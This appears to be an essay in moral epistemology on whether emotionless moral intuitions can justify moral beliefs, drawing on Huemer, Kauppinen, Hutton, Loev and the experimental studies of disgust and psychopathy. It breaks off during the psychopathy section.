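# Can moral intuitions without emotion justify beliefs about value?

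## What does it mean for an intuition without emotion to justify a belief?

A moral intuition is a state in which a moral claim strikes someone as true when she considers it, without her consciously reasoning to it. For example, most people have the intuition that it is unjust to punish a person for a crime he did not commit. Moral philosophers rely heavily on such intuitions. They describe a case, ask what seems right in it, and count it against a theory if the theory implies something else. Many intuitions come with indignation, pity or disgust, but others seem to come with no feeling at all. Someone might read that a dose of medicine can save either five people or one, and find it better to save the five without feeling anything in particular. Psychologists are largely the ones who study whether intuitions really occur without emotion, while moral epistemology, the branch of philosophy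 that asks how people can know or reasonably believe that anything is good or bad, right or wrong, addresses whether such intuitions give people a reason to hold the beliefs they base on them.

Both questions require some definitions first, because "intuition", "without emotion" and "justify" each have more than one meaning, and the meanings are easy to confuse.

### Seeming and believing

Philosophers call an experience in which something appears to be the case, whether or not one believes it, a seeming. Huemer, in *Moral Knowledge* (2005), uses the Müller-Lyer illusion to show that how things appear differs from what a person believes. In the illusion, two horizontal lines are equal in length, but one has ordinary arrowheads on its ends and the other has reversed arrowheads, with the fins opening outward. The line with the reversed arrowheads looks longer, and it still looks longer to someone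 who has measured both lines and no longer believes that they differ.

Huemer takes intuitions to be seemings that come from thinking about a claim, as opposed to perceiving, remembering or looking inward, and that do not depend on inference from other beliefs. (His wording excludes hidden inferences as well as conscious ones. A person can tell only whether she reasoned consciously, so the looser definition above is easier to apply, at the price of letting in some states that a hidden inference produced.)

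What seems true and what we believe can также differ in ethics. A doctor has five patients who will die without organ transplants, and a healthy patient, in for a check-up, whose organs would suit all five. Some philosophers hold that the right act is always the one with the best consequences, which here means killing the one to save the five. Huemer observes that even they admit that killing the healthy patient seems wrong. They still have the intuition though they disbelieve it, just as the line looks the same after we measure it. In *A Humean Theory of Moral Intuition*, Kauppinen adds an argument from the philosopher Ole Koksvik. If the intuition were itself a belief, a man who believes that the killing is right while it still seems wrong to him would have contradictory beliefs, and we could fault him for it. But he is not irrational in that way.

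An intuition can support a belief only if it is distinct from that belief, and it can help decide between moral theories only if it does not simply reflect the theory a person already holds. Huemer allows that theories may influence intuitions to some extent, much as background beliefs influence perception.

Some intuitionists have used the word "intuition" differently. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionism in Ethics* points out that W. D. Ross, the most influential intuitionist of the twentieth century, tended to build on the firm moral convictions of thoughtful people, and convictions are beliefs. But many beliefs involve no intuition. In *Moral Intuition*, Bedke says he believes that he was born on March 18th and is inclined to believe that his son will speak French fluently. He has good evidence for both but finds neither intuitive. A guess is even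 less like an intuition, because a person can pick an answer without it seeming true to her at all. A hunch that a colleague will let you down is a leaning towards one answer, and you can have that leaning without the claim seeming true.

Psychologists often use "intuition" more broadly, for any output of System 1, their name for quick, automatic and effortless mental processing. Kauppinen's example is the thought that rainy summers increase sales of holidays in the sun, which comes fast but is probably a rough inference from experience. An intuition in the philosopher's sense, on the other hand, may take work to reach. A reader may need ten minutes to get the details of a hard case straight before anything about it strikes her as right or wrong. So speed is a poor test for intuition, and Kauppinen warns that researchers who group all the fast outputs together may not be studying intuitions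 in the philosophical sense. Bedke has the same worry in the newer *Intuitionism in Ethics*, since System 1 probably also produces hunches and impulses that don't involve any claim seeming true.

### Three senses of "without emotion"

"Affect" means emotions, moods and feelings that are positive or negative, however faint. An intuition can lack affect in three different ways, which one example can illustrate.

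A man promises to drive his neighbour to hospital. On the morning of the appointment, he stays in bed because he can't be bothered to get up. Ana, Ben and Cleo hear the story, and it strikes each of them that what he did was wrong. Ana is indignant. Ben is calm and finds no annoyance when he looks for it, although broken promises have made him indignant in the past. Cleo has never felt indignation, guilt or any other moral emotion.

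In the plainest sense, an intuition is without emotion if the person feels nothing when having it. Ben and Cleo both meet this standard, which is strict because it excludes even faint affect. Hume wrote of "calm passions", emotions felt so faintly that people easily overlook them. Someone with a calm passion of disapproval would not be in Ben's position.

In a different sense, an intuition is without emotion if no affective process helps to produce it. What the person feels doesn't settle whether this is so. Ana is indignant, but perhaps she first saw that the act was wrong and became indignant as a result, so her indignation did not help to produce the intuition. Ben feels nothing, but a long-standing readiness to be indignant may still have helped to produce his. Kauppinen compares such a readiness to a liking for chocolate ice cream, which may show itself as delight in eating it, but also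 as an inclination, without any feeling, to stop by the supermarket freezer.

He also gives a moral case, the philosophers' example of pushing a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. After reading it 468 times, he writes, perhaps he no longer responds with even the calmest passion. He is still drawn to think the push is wrong, but he considers this only an attraction to believe, left over from the sentiment, and not an intuition. Presumably he would describe Ben the same way if Ben feels as little as the example requires. Ben's example stipulates that it still strikes him as true that breaking the promise was wrong, but whether real people are ever like that is an empirical question.

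Finally, a person may never have had the relevant emotions. Cleo's case is like this, and it is the most demanding of the three with respect to moral emotions, because she feels none now and has no past indignation that could still affect her. Other feelings, such as a dread of punishment or a distaste for disorder, might still influence her response to the story without being moral emotions. For hers to be a clean case, we have to suppose that no such feelings influence her response either.

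| | Feels something now | Affect helps to produce the intuition | Has had moral emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | perhaps | yes |
| Ben | no | perhaps | yes |
| Cleo | no | no | no |

The two entries are "perhaps" because Ben's calm doesn't prove that emotion plays no part in his intuition. His calm is evidence about what he feels, and a claim about what causes his intuition needs evidence of its own.

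### Justification and what defeats it

An intuition justifies a belief when it gives the thinker good reason to hold the belief. (Justifying an act is different, and the man in bed has no justification of that kind.) The belief also has to rest on the intuition. If Cleo thinks promise-breaking is wrong only because her father told her so, her belief doesn't rest on her intuition, even though the intuition may be a good reason for it.

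The justification at issue is prima facie, meaning that a belief has some support, which stands unless something defeats it. Huemer gives the example of a glass of water. If I seem to see one on the table, that is enough to justify my believing that it is there. If my hand then passes through it, and a dozen other people in the room see no glass, I may give up the belief, but it was still reasonable at first. Huemer uses the example against critics such as Karl Popper, who took intuitionists to be claiming that whatever a person intuits must be true.

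A belief's justification can be defeated in two ways. Suppose Ben learns that the neighbour had rung the night before to say that she no longer needed the lift. That is evidence directly against the claim that staying in bed was wrong. Suppose instead that, since Ben began taking a new medicine, everything has struck him as wrong, even returning library books. He has learnt nothing about the promise, and staying in bed may well have been wrong, but he has lost his reason to trust the intuition. Philosophers call this an undercutting defeater, a reason to doubt that the ground of a belief supports it. Someone who believes a wall is red because it looks red has such a reason when they discover that a red lamp is shining on it.

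Justification also comes in degrees. Huemer asks whether one should switch a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one person, and most people answer yes. He then replaces the one person with a pile of sand, and everyone answers yes. He thinks the belief about the sand case is better justified because that case is clearer. So even if unemotional intuitions justify beliefs, they may do so weakly, and a weak justification is easier to defeat.

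### The regress of reasons

Philosophers are interested in intuitions partly because argument alone cannot justify all our moral beliefs. If we ask Ana why the man was wrong to stay in bed, she may answer that his neighbour was relying on him. If we ask why that matters, she may say that it is wrong to let people rely on you and then fail them for no good reason. If we ask why again, she will probably repeat herself.

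The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* presents the problem as an argument about all beliefs. Suppose a belief can be justified only by inference from other justified beliefs. Then the chain of support behind any belief either goes on forever or circles back on itself. Human minds are finite and contain no endless chains of justified beliefs, and a circular argument is never a good reason to believe its conclusion. It would follow that nobody has a justified belief about anything.

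Few people accept that conclusion, and there are several ways to avoid it. Foundationalists deny the opening supposition. They hold that some beliefs are justified without inference, and that the rest build on these. Coherentists deny that justification forms a chain, and hold that beliefs support one another as parts of a system that fits together. Contextualists think that some beliefs need no defence in the circumstances at hand, though they may need it in others.

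Huemer adds that nobody can derive a moral belief from wholly non-moral premises. If so, no number of facts about hospitals and neighbours is enough to infer a first moral belief, and at least one moral belief must start without being inferred from another belief.

Intuitions look attractive here because an intuition is not a belief, so it does not need a justification of its own. Similarly, when one line looks longer than another, a person's belief that it is longer needs justification, but the line's looking longer does not. Bedke calls seemings in this role "unjustified justifiers". Something that can justify a belief without needing justification itself would stop the regress.

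If the coherentists and contextualists are mistaken, the argument shows that something must stop the regress, but it leaves open whether moral intuitions can. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a moral sceptic whom the encyclopedia discusses, allows that perception may stop the regress for ordinary empirical beliefs. He finds no good grounds for thinking people have a faculty that does the same for moral beliefs, and concludes that moral beliefs lack justification. The regress argument also gives no reason to prefer unemotional starting points to emotional ones.

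Philosophers in the eighteenth century already disagreed about whether the chain of reasons ends in feeling or in understanding. Hume, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), argued that reason can lay out every fact about an act of ingratitude and that the blame which follows is "an active feeling or sentiment". He also described a regress in which a man exercises for his health and wants health because sickness is painful, but can give no reason why he hates pain. Kauppinen reads this passage as saying that moral justification ends in sentiment, but Hume's chain consists of things people want, and a further argument is needed to show what they are justified in believing. Richard Price, a Welsh minister and philosopher writing a few years later, in part against Hume, agreed that reasons come to an end. But in the extracts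 published as *How Do We Know What's Right?*, he maintains that the understanding perceives right and wrong as immediately as it perceives that two lines are equal. Feelings usually accompany the perception, but as its "effects and concomitants", like the pleasure of discovering a truth. Hume had also argued that once all the facts are in, the understanding has nothing left to infer. Price answers this in *A Review of the Principal Questions in Morals*, the work from which those extracts come, by separating intuition from deduction and complaining that those who deny reason a role in moral ideas usually consider only deduction.

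Price and Hume would disagree about everyone in the example except perhaps Ben. For Price, Ana's indignation comes after she has seen that the act was wrong; for Hume, her disapproval is a feeling from the start. Hume thought that a person who felt no indignation or compassion at Cicero's account of a villain's crimes could not find what the villainy consisted in, so on his view Cleo would have very little on which to base a moral judgment. Price asked whether a "Being purely intelligent" would not approve of securing happiness for itself. This being is a precursor of Cleo, but it lacks less than she does. It has no sensation but still has desire, because Price thought that every being must desire its own happiness.

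### Two accounts of what justifies

Suppose Cleo now believes, based on her intuition, that the man acted wrongly. Philosophers disagree about what else must be true for her belief to be justified.

Internalist accounts hold that justification depends on the thinker's own point of view. The claim appears true to her, and she has no reason to doubt the appearance. One such account is phenomenal conservatism, the principle that if something seems true to a person, she has some justification for believing it, as long as there are no defeaters. Externalist accounts hold that justification depends on a connection with the facts, whether or not the thinker can tell that the connection holds. An externalist may ask, for instance, whether Cleo's intuition is reliable, that is, whether a claim is likely to be true given that it strikes her in this way.

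Bedke describes an example that internalists favour, in which an evil demon deceives us so thoroughly that nothing is as it seems, and we have no inkling of it. According to phenomenal conservatism, our beliefs are still justified, because things seem to us exactly as they would if we were not deceived. People who find that verdict right are drawn to internalism. An externalist who thinks justification requires a reliable process will say that our beliefs are unjustified as well as false.

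The philosopher David Copp offers an example in support of externalism. Most people who use dollar bills recognise them reliably, though hardly anyone could explain the physical, economic and political conditions that make a piece of paper a dollar bill. They are plainly justified in thinking "here is a dollar bill", and Copp concludes that their reliability justifies them. He also argues that at least some people have a similarly reliable moral sensitivity. The example works best against demanding forms of internalism, which require a thinker to have in mind whatever makes her belief true or supports it. It is a much weaker objection to phenomenal conservatism, because the bill does look like a dollar bill to the person holding it.

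A cleaner test compares two possible pasts for Cleo. In one, she came to find promise-breaking wrong through years of noticing what it did to people. In the other, a tutor trained her as a child to find wrong whatever he disliked, which included whistling, brown shoes and broken promises. In both, she has forgotten how she learnt this, and her intuition about the story of the neighbour is equally clear. If only appearances count, her belief has the same justification in both pasts, but if justification requires a connection with the facts, the belief the tutor gave her may have none, even though it is true. If she found out about the tutor, the two sides would largely agree again, because she would then have an undercutting defeater.

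The choice of account also affects which sense of "without emotion" matters. Someone who looks to appearances must settle whether a claim can seem true to a person who feels nothing, and whether the missing feeling takes anything away from the seeming. Someone who looks to connections will care little about what Ben feels in itself, and more about the process that produced his intuition and whether a person could acquire a good process without ever having had the emotions, as Cleo supposedly did. Some philosophers, including Russ Shafer-Landau, combine elements of both accounts, and they would have to consider all these questions before deciding whether Cleo's belief is justified.

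## Do moral intuitions occur without emotion?

Some philosophers would reject the example's stipulation that Ben and Cleo find the broken promise wrong but feel nothing. Sentimentalists about intuition hold that substantive moral intuitions, those about which things are right, wrong, good or bad, consist of emotional responses. On their view, a person who feels no emotion can believe, or be inclined to believe, that the man did wrong, but what he did cannot strike her as wrong. If they are right, nobody has unemotional intuitions of this kind, and there is no point in asking what such intuitions justify.

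The sentimentalists' case is mostly philosophical. Psychologists have run many relevant experiments on how people judge acts, but a judgment need not come from an intuition.

### Kauppinen's argument that intuitions are emotions

Kauppinen starts from what moral intuitions share with other intuitions. If we attend to the claim that nothing can be both blue and yellow all over, it strikes us as true. So does the claim that it is wrong to push an unsuspecting man off a footbridge to stop a trolley. Both experiences are spontaneous, because we don't choose them or reason our way to them. They are also compelling. We seem to be seeing how things are, which draws us to believe the claim, but the experience is not itself a belief.

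He thinks moral intuitions differ from other intuitions in how they feel and in what they move us to do. As a teenager, he read descriptions of torture in Holocaust literature and came to have the intuition that it is wrong, which gripped him in a way that grasping a valid inference never does. To illustrate the second difference, he describes walking past a beggar on a rainy day. He is fairly convinced that giving money to beggars does them no good, but when he looks at the weather-worn face, it sometimes seems to him that he ought to give this time, and he feels a pull to do it. In *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation*, Kauppinen (2013) adds that different moral intuitions motivate different actions. For example, someone whose own act seems depraved to her may want to hide, while someone whose act seems unjust to her may want to make amends.

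Intellectual intuitionists such as Huemer hold that moral intuitions differ from intuitions about logic or colour only in content. Kauppinen objects that content cannot explain the differences in how these intuitions feel and whether they move people to act. He assumes that both depend on what kind of state an intuition is, not on what it is about. For example, wanting to be in Rome and believing that one is in Rome have the same content, but only the desire motivates someone to travel there. He also accepts the Humean theory of motivation, according to which a state that only represents how things are cannot move a person to act. Moral intuitions can represent an act as wrong accurately or inaccurately, as beliefs can, but they also move people, as desires do, so he concludes that they must be a kind of state that both represents and motivates.

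Many philosophers think that emotions both present things as being a certain way and motivate action. Fear of a bear presents the bear as dangerous and moves the person to get away from it. Like intuitions, emotions also arise involuntarily, and they are not beliefs, because a person can fear getting on a plane while believing that flying is safe. Kauppinen admits that something is wrong with her state of mind, but she is not contradicting herself.

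Kauppinen argues that substantive moral intuitions consist of emotions that manifest moral sentiments, roughly as a statue consists of clay. By a moral sentiment he means a disposition to blame or praise that comes with an expectation that others share the response. He says he is impatient and resents people who drive below the speed limit in good weather, but he doesn't expect anyone else to share this resentment, so it doesn't manifest a moral sentiment. When a driver cuts in front of him, he does expect others to share his resentment, and he is disposed to blame those who don't. He argues that his account best explains all the features together and requires no mysterious new kind of mental state.

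The argument does not fully support this conclusion. Kauppinen's evidence is that moral intuitions "can and often do" have a distinctive feel, and that they can move people to act. If many moral intuitions have both features, emotion may well be the best explanation of those. It doesn't follow that emotion also explains intuitions that have neither feature, and Ben's is supposed to be one of these.

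A critic may also suspect that Kauppinen has the order of intuition and emotion wrong. Price thought that the understanding perceives the wrong first and that feeling follows. If so, the emotion would explain why a moral intuition is compelling and motivates us, but the intuition itself would be as unemotional as any other. Kauppinen replies that this treats a feeling as a bare sensation that presents nothing. He borrows an example from the philosopher Uriah Kriegel, whose grief at his grandfather's death itself presented the death as a loss, rather than being a set of bodily sensations with an unemotional appreciation of the loss added on.

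This is a good reason to think that some emotions present things as good or bad, but not that only emotions can. Kauppinen compares someone who represents a death as a loss without feeling the loss to a colour-blind person who believes that something is red. The comparison holds only if someone who doesn't feel the loss has no other direct access to value. That would follow if wrongness were response-dependent, as being funny depends on amusement. But the way intuitions feel can't establish that wrongness is response-dependent, because that is a claim about what wrongness is.

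### Hutton's cases

Hutton, in *Moral Experience*, argues from stories in which people change their minds. Fred, an example from the philosopher Richard Werner, is a convinced utilitarian. He has considered the objection that his theory would permit slavery in some rare circumstances, and has decided that slavery would then be justified. Then he watches *Roots*, a 1977 television series about slavery, and gives up utilitarianism because slavery is obviously wrong. Hutton points out that Fred must have felt horror and anguish as he watched.

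Hutton then changes the story in two ways. In the first, Barney has Fred's beliefs and understands what the characters think and feel, but he lacks emotional empathy and watches the whole series unmoved. Hutton thinks it very unlikely that Barney would change his mind. In the second, Wilma reads the novel on which the series was based instead of watching it. She feels what Fred felt and changes her mind as he did, though she has seen only words on a page. So in these cases the moral experience occurs when, and only when, the emotion does, and it doesn't depend on perceiving slavery. Hutton concludes that the experience consists of the emotion.

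Hutton finds the same pattern in a story about a man who condemns unmarried couples for living together. The man comes to admire the couple next door, then learns that they are unmarried and can't bring himself to find anything wrong with their living together. Hutton expects that a neighbour who had merely found them pleasant enough would have kept his principles and condemned them.

Hutton thinks the emotion already presents slavery as wrong, so there is no need to add a separate perception of wrongness. A rival could say that the emotion causes such a perception, and that this perception is the real moral experience, but it is hard to see what Wilma could be perceiving.

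Barney is imaginary, so Hutton's prediction about him depends on evidence about real people who lack emotional empathy. Hutton cites research suggesting that, without rules to apply, such people struggle to make moral judgments that don't depend on authority, but other studies of psychopathy, discussed below, have more mixed results.

The other limit is that Hutton wants to explain moral beliefs that come from an encounter with a situation. He explicitly sets them apart from beliefs that come from thinking alone, and part of his reason for crediting Fred with an experience is that Fred had already thought about slavery at length without changing his mind. Intuitions, in the sense used here, come from thinking about a claim. A reader could accept everything Hutton says about Fred and still hold that thinking about a case sometimes makes an act seem wrong without any feeling. (Wilma is a borderline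 case, because imagining a scene is one way of thinking about it.)

McGrath (2025), in *What (if anything) is Moral Experience?*, objects to the inference itself. Suppose Alice watches a film of *The Scarlet Letter* and Betty reads the novel, and both come to believe that Hester is wearing a scarlet letter. Betty has seen nothing red, but nobody would conclude from this that experiences of colour aren't perceptual. People can arrive at a belief about colour in more than one way, and McGrath thinks the same holds for beliefs about right and wrong. She is willing to grant that Fred's emotion explains the difference between him and Barney, but says nothing follows from this about what moral experiences in general are.

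McGrath's objection seems right, because Hutton's cases can't show that emotion is the only way people form moral beliefs. They show at most that it is one way, and perhaps the usual one when a person abandons a theory she has thought through.

According to McGrath, defenders of views like Hutton's have two replies to people who seem to make such judgments while feeling nothing. One is that the judgment isn't of the relevant kind, for example because it is unjustified or because the person inferred it. The other is that the person has a low-level emotion that she may not have noticed. McGrath needs neither reply, because on her view affect helps people make moral judgments but isn't essential, and a person can sometimes judge without it. She cites research in which children as young as fifteen months show surprise at situations that are "off" and look longer at whatever is wrong. She suggests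 that moral education trains this reaction, so that an adult notices a frustrated parent striking a child in a car park and moves easily from what she sees to the judgment that it was cruel.

Hutton's later paper, *Emotion-enriched moral perception*, takes seriously the idea that emotions shape perception, so that people literally have perceptual experiences of moral properties. In terms of the three senses, affect would then help produce the experience, whether or not the experience consists of affect. *Moral Experience* had treated such a mechanism as highly speculative.

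### Loev's claim about all intuitions

Loev (2022) goes much further than Kauppinen. In *Affectivism about intuitions*, he argues that every intuition is an emotional experience, including the intuition that there is exactly one line between any two points.

Loev lists the features of intuitions and argues that emotions have them too. Intuitions are about something, present it as true or false, push us towards assent without fully committing us, and vary in strength, and we can't produce them at will. He relies most on a feature that other theories have trouble explaining, which is that a claim's seeming false, as 2 + 2 = 5 does, feels like the opposite of a claim's seeming true. Perceptual experiences don't appear to present anything as false, and beliefs don't have much of a feel. But emotions come in felt opposites, such as joy and sadness, or pride and shame. Loev concludes that an intuition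 that something is true is a positive feeling directed at its truth, and that an intuition that something is false is a negative feeling directed at its falsity.

He knows that most people don't notice any emotion when they think about points and lines. He answers that they have violent emotions in mind, whereas intuitions are usually mild emotions. He classes them with what psychologists call epistemic feelings, such as the feeling that a face is familiar or that a word is on the tip of one's tongue.

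If Loev is right, no intuition is entirely without feeling, though the feeling may be faint. Ben would be feeling something when the broken promise strikes him as wrong, even though he finds no feeling when he looks for it. But this wouldn't help a sentimentalist about morality much, because Loev and Kauppinen have different feelings in mind. Kauppinen thinks the intuition that torture is wrong is a bad feeling about torture, while on Loev's theory it would be a mildly good feeling about the claim that torture is wrong. Someone who had never felt indignation or guilt could have the feeling Loev describes, so Cleo could still have her intuition on his theory, as long as she can have the ordinary feeling that something is true.

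Loev says his theory is an empirical claim. It predicts that signs of affect will vary, at least sometimes, when people judge things to be true or false. So far he has only what he calls preliminary evidence. People tend to judge a statement true when it is easy to read and process, and easy processing also produces positive affect. Loev suggests that the affect guides the judgment. He may be right, but the findings would be the same if easy processing caused the affect and the judgment separately. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to change the affect while keeping the ease of processing the same.

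### Intuitions that seem to come without feeling

Kauppinen has three replies to the objection that many people seem to have moral intuitions while perfectly calm, for example when they consider whether to use a dose of medicine to save five people or one.

Kauppinen exempts formal intuitions, such as the intuition that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. Even a nihilist, who thinks that nothing is good or bad, could agree with this. The intuition depends on how comparisons work, so it is the same kind of state as the matching intuition about "bigger than", and he never claimed that intuitions of that sort are emotional. The exemption is reasonable, though the line between formal and substantive intuitions is unclear. He defines substantive intuitions as those about matters on which moral theories at least potentially disagree, and a moral theory could deny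 that "better than" works like "bigger than". The exemption doesn't cover the case of the dose of medicine, since the claim that saving five is better than saving one is substantive.

He says that many substantive intuitions that seem unemotional are what Hume called calm passions. Even a faint emotion presents the act as wrong, so it still counts as an intuition. He thinks this also explains why moral philosophers so rarely describe their intuitions as emotional. Calm passions lack the marks of typical emotions, and philosophers who find a case compelling are reluctant to attribute this to emotion because of its bad reputation. He quotes T. M. Scanlon as an exception. Scanlon told an interviewer that when he thinks about assisted suicide, he imagines lying wounded on a battlefield while a medic refuses him morphine on religious grounds. Scanlon said he would be "pretty angry", and that he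 feels similarly indignant when the state prevents people from getting help to die.

Kauppinen says that a person without even a calm passion has only an "intuitive attraction" to believe the claim, as he himself perhaps has after reading the footbridge case 468 times. In *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation*, he adds that the attraction must belong to a pattern that includes real emotions. Suppose a woman resents it when people use others as mere means. When she reads another trolley case, she may only be inclined to judge that the push is wrong, but this inclination still manifests her sentiment because she does get angry in other cases, or would.

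This may not be the right description of the jaded reader. Someone who agrees with Huemer will say that on the 468th reading the push seems just as wrong as it did at first, and that only the feeling has worn off. The two sides agree on what the reader will answer, what he is inclined to believe and what he feels. They disagree about whether the push still *appears* wrong to him, and the only evidence either side offers is introspection.

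Even outside ethics, introspection doesn't resolve whether a claim seems true to someone or he is merely inclined to believe it. Loev quotes the philosopher Timothy Williamson on an axiom of set theory that many people find intuitive but that Russell's paradox shows to be false. Williamson reports that he is aware of an inclination to believe the axiom, which he resists because he knows better, but of no "intellectual seeming" beyond that. Other philosophers are sure that the axiom still seems true to them. If experts can't agree about an axiom of set theory, a reader who calmly finds a push wrong can hardly be certain whether it seems wrong to him or he is merely inclined to believe that it is.

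### Can the thesis be tested?

In a footnote, Kauppinen responds to a referee who asked whether it could seem to a psychopath without moral sentiments that murder is more seriously wrong than lying. Kauppinen allows that something like this could happen, but he denies that it would be a moral intuition. He would call it a social intuition, a sense that people who care about morality would disapprove of murder more than of lying.

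Each of these replies is plausible alone, but together they leave little that could count against Kauppinen's thesis. If a person reports a calm moral intuition, he can say that she has a feeling too faint to notice. If she clearly has no feeling but is capable of moral emotions, he can call her state an intuitive attraction. If she isn't capable of them, he can call it a social intuition. No report would then be evidence that an unemotional moral intuition had occurred. To this extent the thesis is a decision about how to use the word "intuition", and a critic could accept all of Kauppinen's psychology and use the word more broadly.

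The replies can be tested, though. According to them, an intuitive attraction derives from a sentiment, so the person should feel anger or guilt about some cases of the same kind. We could look for people who consistently judge one sort of outcome worse than another but have never felt angry or guilty about anything of that sort. Finding many such people would count against the idea that calm verdicts always derive from feeling.

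A social intuition is about other people's disapproval, so it should change with what the person expects them to disapprove of. Suppose Cleo grew up among people who saw nothing wrong with breaking promises, but broken promises still struck her as wrong. Her intuition could hardly be a sense of what the people around her would condemn. Kauppinen could say that she has a wider group of moralists in mind, but he would then need independent evidence that she does.

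Calm passions are harder to test for, since a feeling a person can't detect might still show up in her body or behavior. In *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment*, May (2018) reports that Zachary Horne and Derek Powell measured emotional experience more finely than brain scans can and found no strong correlation with automatic moral judgments. If most such judgments rested on calm passions, one might expect a stronger correlation. But Kauppinen could attribute the weak correlation to intuitive attractions, or to judgments that never came from an intuition.

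He also has a fallback, "modest" response to the objection that emotions only accompany moral intuitions. On this view, some substantive moral intuitions are emotions and others are intellectual. If so, he suspects that intuitions about general principles are most likely to be intellectual and those about particular cases are most likely to be emotional. He finds this untidy, but consistent with everything he has said about how emotions can present things as wrong.

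His evidence supports only the modest position. He observed that moral intuitions often grip us and often move us, and the modest position fits this observation without covering the rest. It is also compatible with the cases of Ben and Cleo. To rule them out, he needs what he calls the bold response, which depends on wrongness being response-dependent. So on the philosophical arguments alone, substantive moral intuitions without emotion remain possible, and we have to study people to find out whether they have them.

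### What the experiments measure

May (2018), who surveys the psychological evidence, defends rationalism, the view that moral judgment comes from reasoning and that mere feelings are not essential to it. A sentimentalist might read some of these studies more generously than he does, but he also reports results that count against his view.

In almost all of the studies, participants read short descriptions of acts and say how wrong or acceptable each one is. The researchers then draw conclusions about what caused the answers. But an answer may express an intuition, something the participant learnt at school, a quick calculation, or a guess about what the researcher wants to hear. Kauppinen says that survey responses aren't intuitions in his sense. So evidence that people reach moral *judgments* without emotion is only indirect evidence that they have moral *intuitions* without it. It is better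 evidence when the answer is quick, the participant can't explain it, and nobody is likely to have taught it to her.

May supports his own view with experiments in which researchers change one detail of a story and see whether people's answers change. People judge it worse to kill an enemy than to let him die. They condemn someone who poisons a colleague's coffee far more if she did it on purpose than if she mistook the poison for sugar. They give weight to consequences in stories about damaged property and lost money as well as death. May also cites work by Shaun Nichols and Ron Mallon in which people keep track of broken rules even when nothing in the story is emotionally charged. People usually aren't aware of the principle that would explain their answers. May infers that they are reasoning unconsciously from information about outcomes, actions and intentions, and that observers easily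 mistake the quick result for an emotional reaction.

We would expect these results if unemotional moral verdicts were common. But they don't rule out emotion, because anger is also sensitive to whether someone did harm on purpose. A participant might notice the poisoner's intention, become angry, and condemn her because of that anger.

The states that May describes count as intuitions on the definition used here. But if May is right about the unconscious reasoning, many of them fail Huemer's stricter definition, which rules out hidden inference. May's evidence therefore gives Huemer less support than it appears to, even though both think that moral judgment can occur without emotion.

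### Adding disgust

To find out whether emotion itself changes moral judgment, researchers have to separate it from the thoughts that come with it. This is very hard with most emotions. May points out that if I am angry because someone stole my wallet, my anger comes with the belief that the theft was unjustified, and either one might make me judge the theft wrong. Researchers have therefore relied heavily on incidental disgust, which is disgust at something unrelated to the act that participants are judging.

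In a typical experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to feel disgust or not, and then everyone rates how morally wrong the behaviour in the same stories is. Researchers have produced disgust by seating people at a dirty desk, releasing a foul smell, showing a film clip that involves faeces, or serving a bitter drink. Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust whenever they read a particular word. When one of their stories about bribery contained the word, the average rating was 91.28 on a scale from 0 ("not at all morally wrong") to 100 ("extremely morally wrong"), compared with 78.73 in the control group.

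May gives several reasons not to put much weight on this difference, although it looks sizeable. All the participants were easy to hypnotise. In another set of experiments, the effect appeared mainly in people who paid unusual attention to their own bodily feelings. Most of the stories showed no effect. Both groups thought bribery was wrong, so disgust made the verdict harsher but did not reverse it.

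In 2015 Justin Landy and Geoff Goodwin published a meta-analysis of 51 experiments with over 5,000 participants. Disgust made moral judgments harsher by d = 0.11 on average, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. If the ratings follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen disgusted participant would give a harsher rating than a randomly chosen control participant about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

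Even this estimate may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Landy and Goodwin examined both published and unpublished experiments and found a small, fairly reliable effect only in the published ones. They concluded that the effect is extremely small at best and may not exist.

An earlier result also failed to replicate. Nichols had found that easily disgusted people were more inclined than others to treat disgusting breaches of etiquette, such as snorting and spitting into a napkin at dinner, as though they were moral wrongs. Even in his small sample, the two groups didn't differ on whether the behaviour was permissible. Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the study with a much larger sample and didn't find the effect. They measured disgust sensitivity two weeks before asking about the napkin, so that participants were less likely to connect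 the two.

There is less work on other emotions. Angelika Seidel and Jesse Prinz played participants irritating noise to make them angry and uplifting music to make them happy. Anger made condemnation slightly harsher, and happiness slightly increased praise and the sense of obligation. Here emotion did sometimes move the average answer across the midpoint of the scale, but only because the control group's average was already near it. May adds that irritating noise might also distract people from the details of the story. All these results came from one laboratory.

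The disgust experiments bear on the second sense of "without emotion", which concerns whether affect helps produce a moral verdict. They give good evidence that one kind of affect, disgust from an outside source, contributes almost nothing to the verdict. This removes what May, quoting Landy and Goodwin, considers the best experimental support for the view that emotion largely drives moral judgment.

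But it barely weakens Kauppinen's view. He thinks moral intuitions consist of emotions about the act, felt at their best from an impartial point of view. He wants people to set aside influences like a bad smell in the room. He could even welcome a finding that bad smells make no difference, since critics often complain that emotions are fickle. The experiments also only *add* an emotion, so they don't show whether people would still make their moral verdicts without the usual emotions. Researchers can't easily remove those emotions in a laboratory, so they have to study people in whom injury or development has already partly removed them.

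### Brain damage and psychopathy

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, helps process emotion, among other things. People whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex is damaged in adulthood have usually had a normal moral upbringing and felt guilt and indignation for decades before the damage. They resemble Ben, who feels nothing now but has been indignant in the past.

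May cites evidence on both sides. Some moral judgments do seem to change after damage to brain regions involved in emotion. Joshua Greene and others take this, along with brain-imaging studies, as a sign that emotion drives our quick moral verdicts. But May also cites a 2003 review in which the philosopher Adina Roskies concludes that damage in adulthood mainly impairs motivation. The patients can still tell right from wrong, but this knowledge no longer motivates them in the normal way. May warns that lesion studies are imprecise, because no brain region handles only emotion.

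If Roskies is right, people can go on making moral judgments after losing much of the feeling that used to accompany them, which is evidence about the first sense. But emotion may still have played a part in producing those judgments, because a patient may be relying on convictions she formed when her emotions were intact. Kauppinen would say that she has moral beliefs and perhaps intuitive attractions, like a reader who has seen the footbridge case too often.

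To test the third sense, we need people who never had the emotions, and psychopaths come closest. They are callous, impulsive and manipulative, and feel little guilt, remorse or empathy. The condition is developmental, so the deficit goes back to childhood. Researchers usually diagnose psychopathy with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist, which scores personality traits and past offences.

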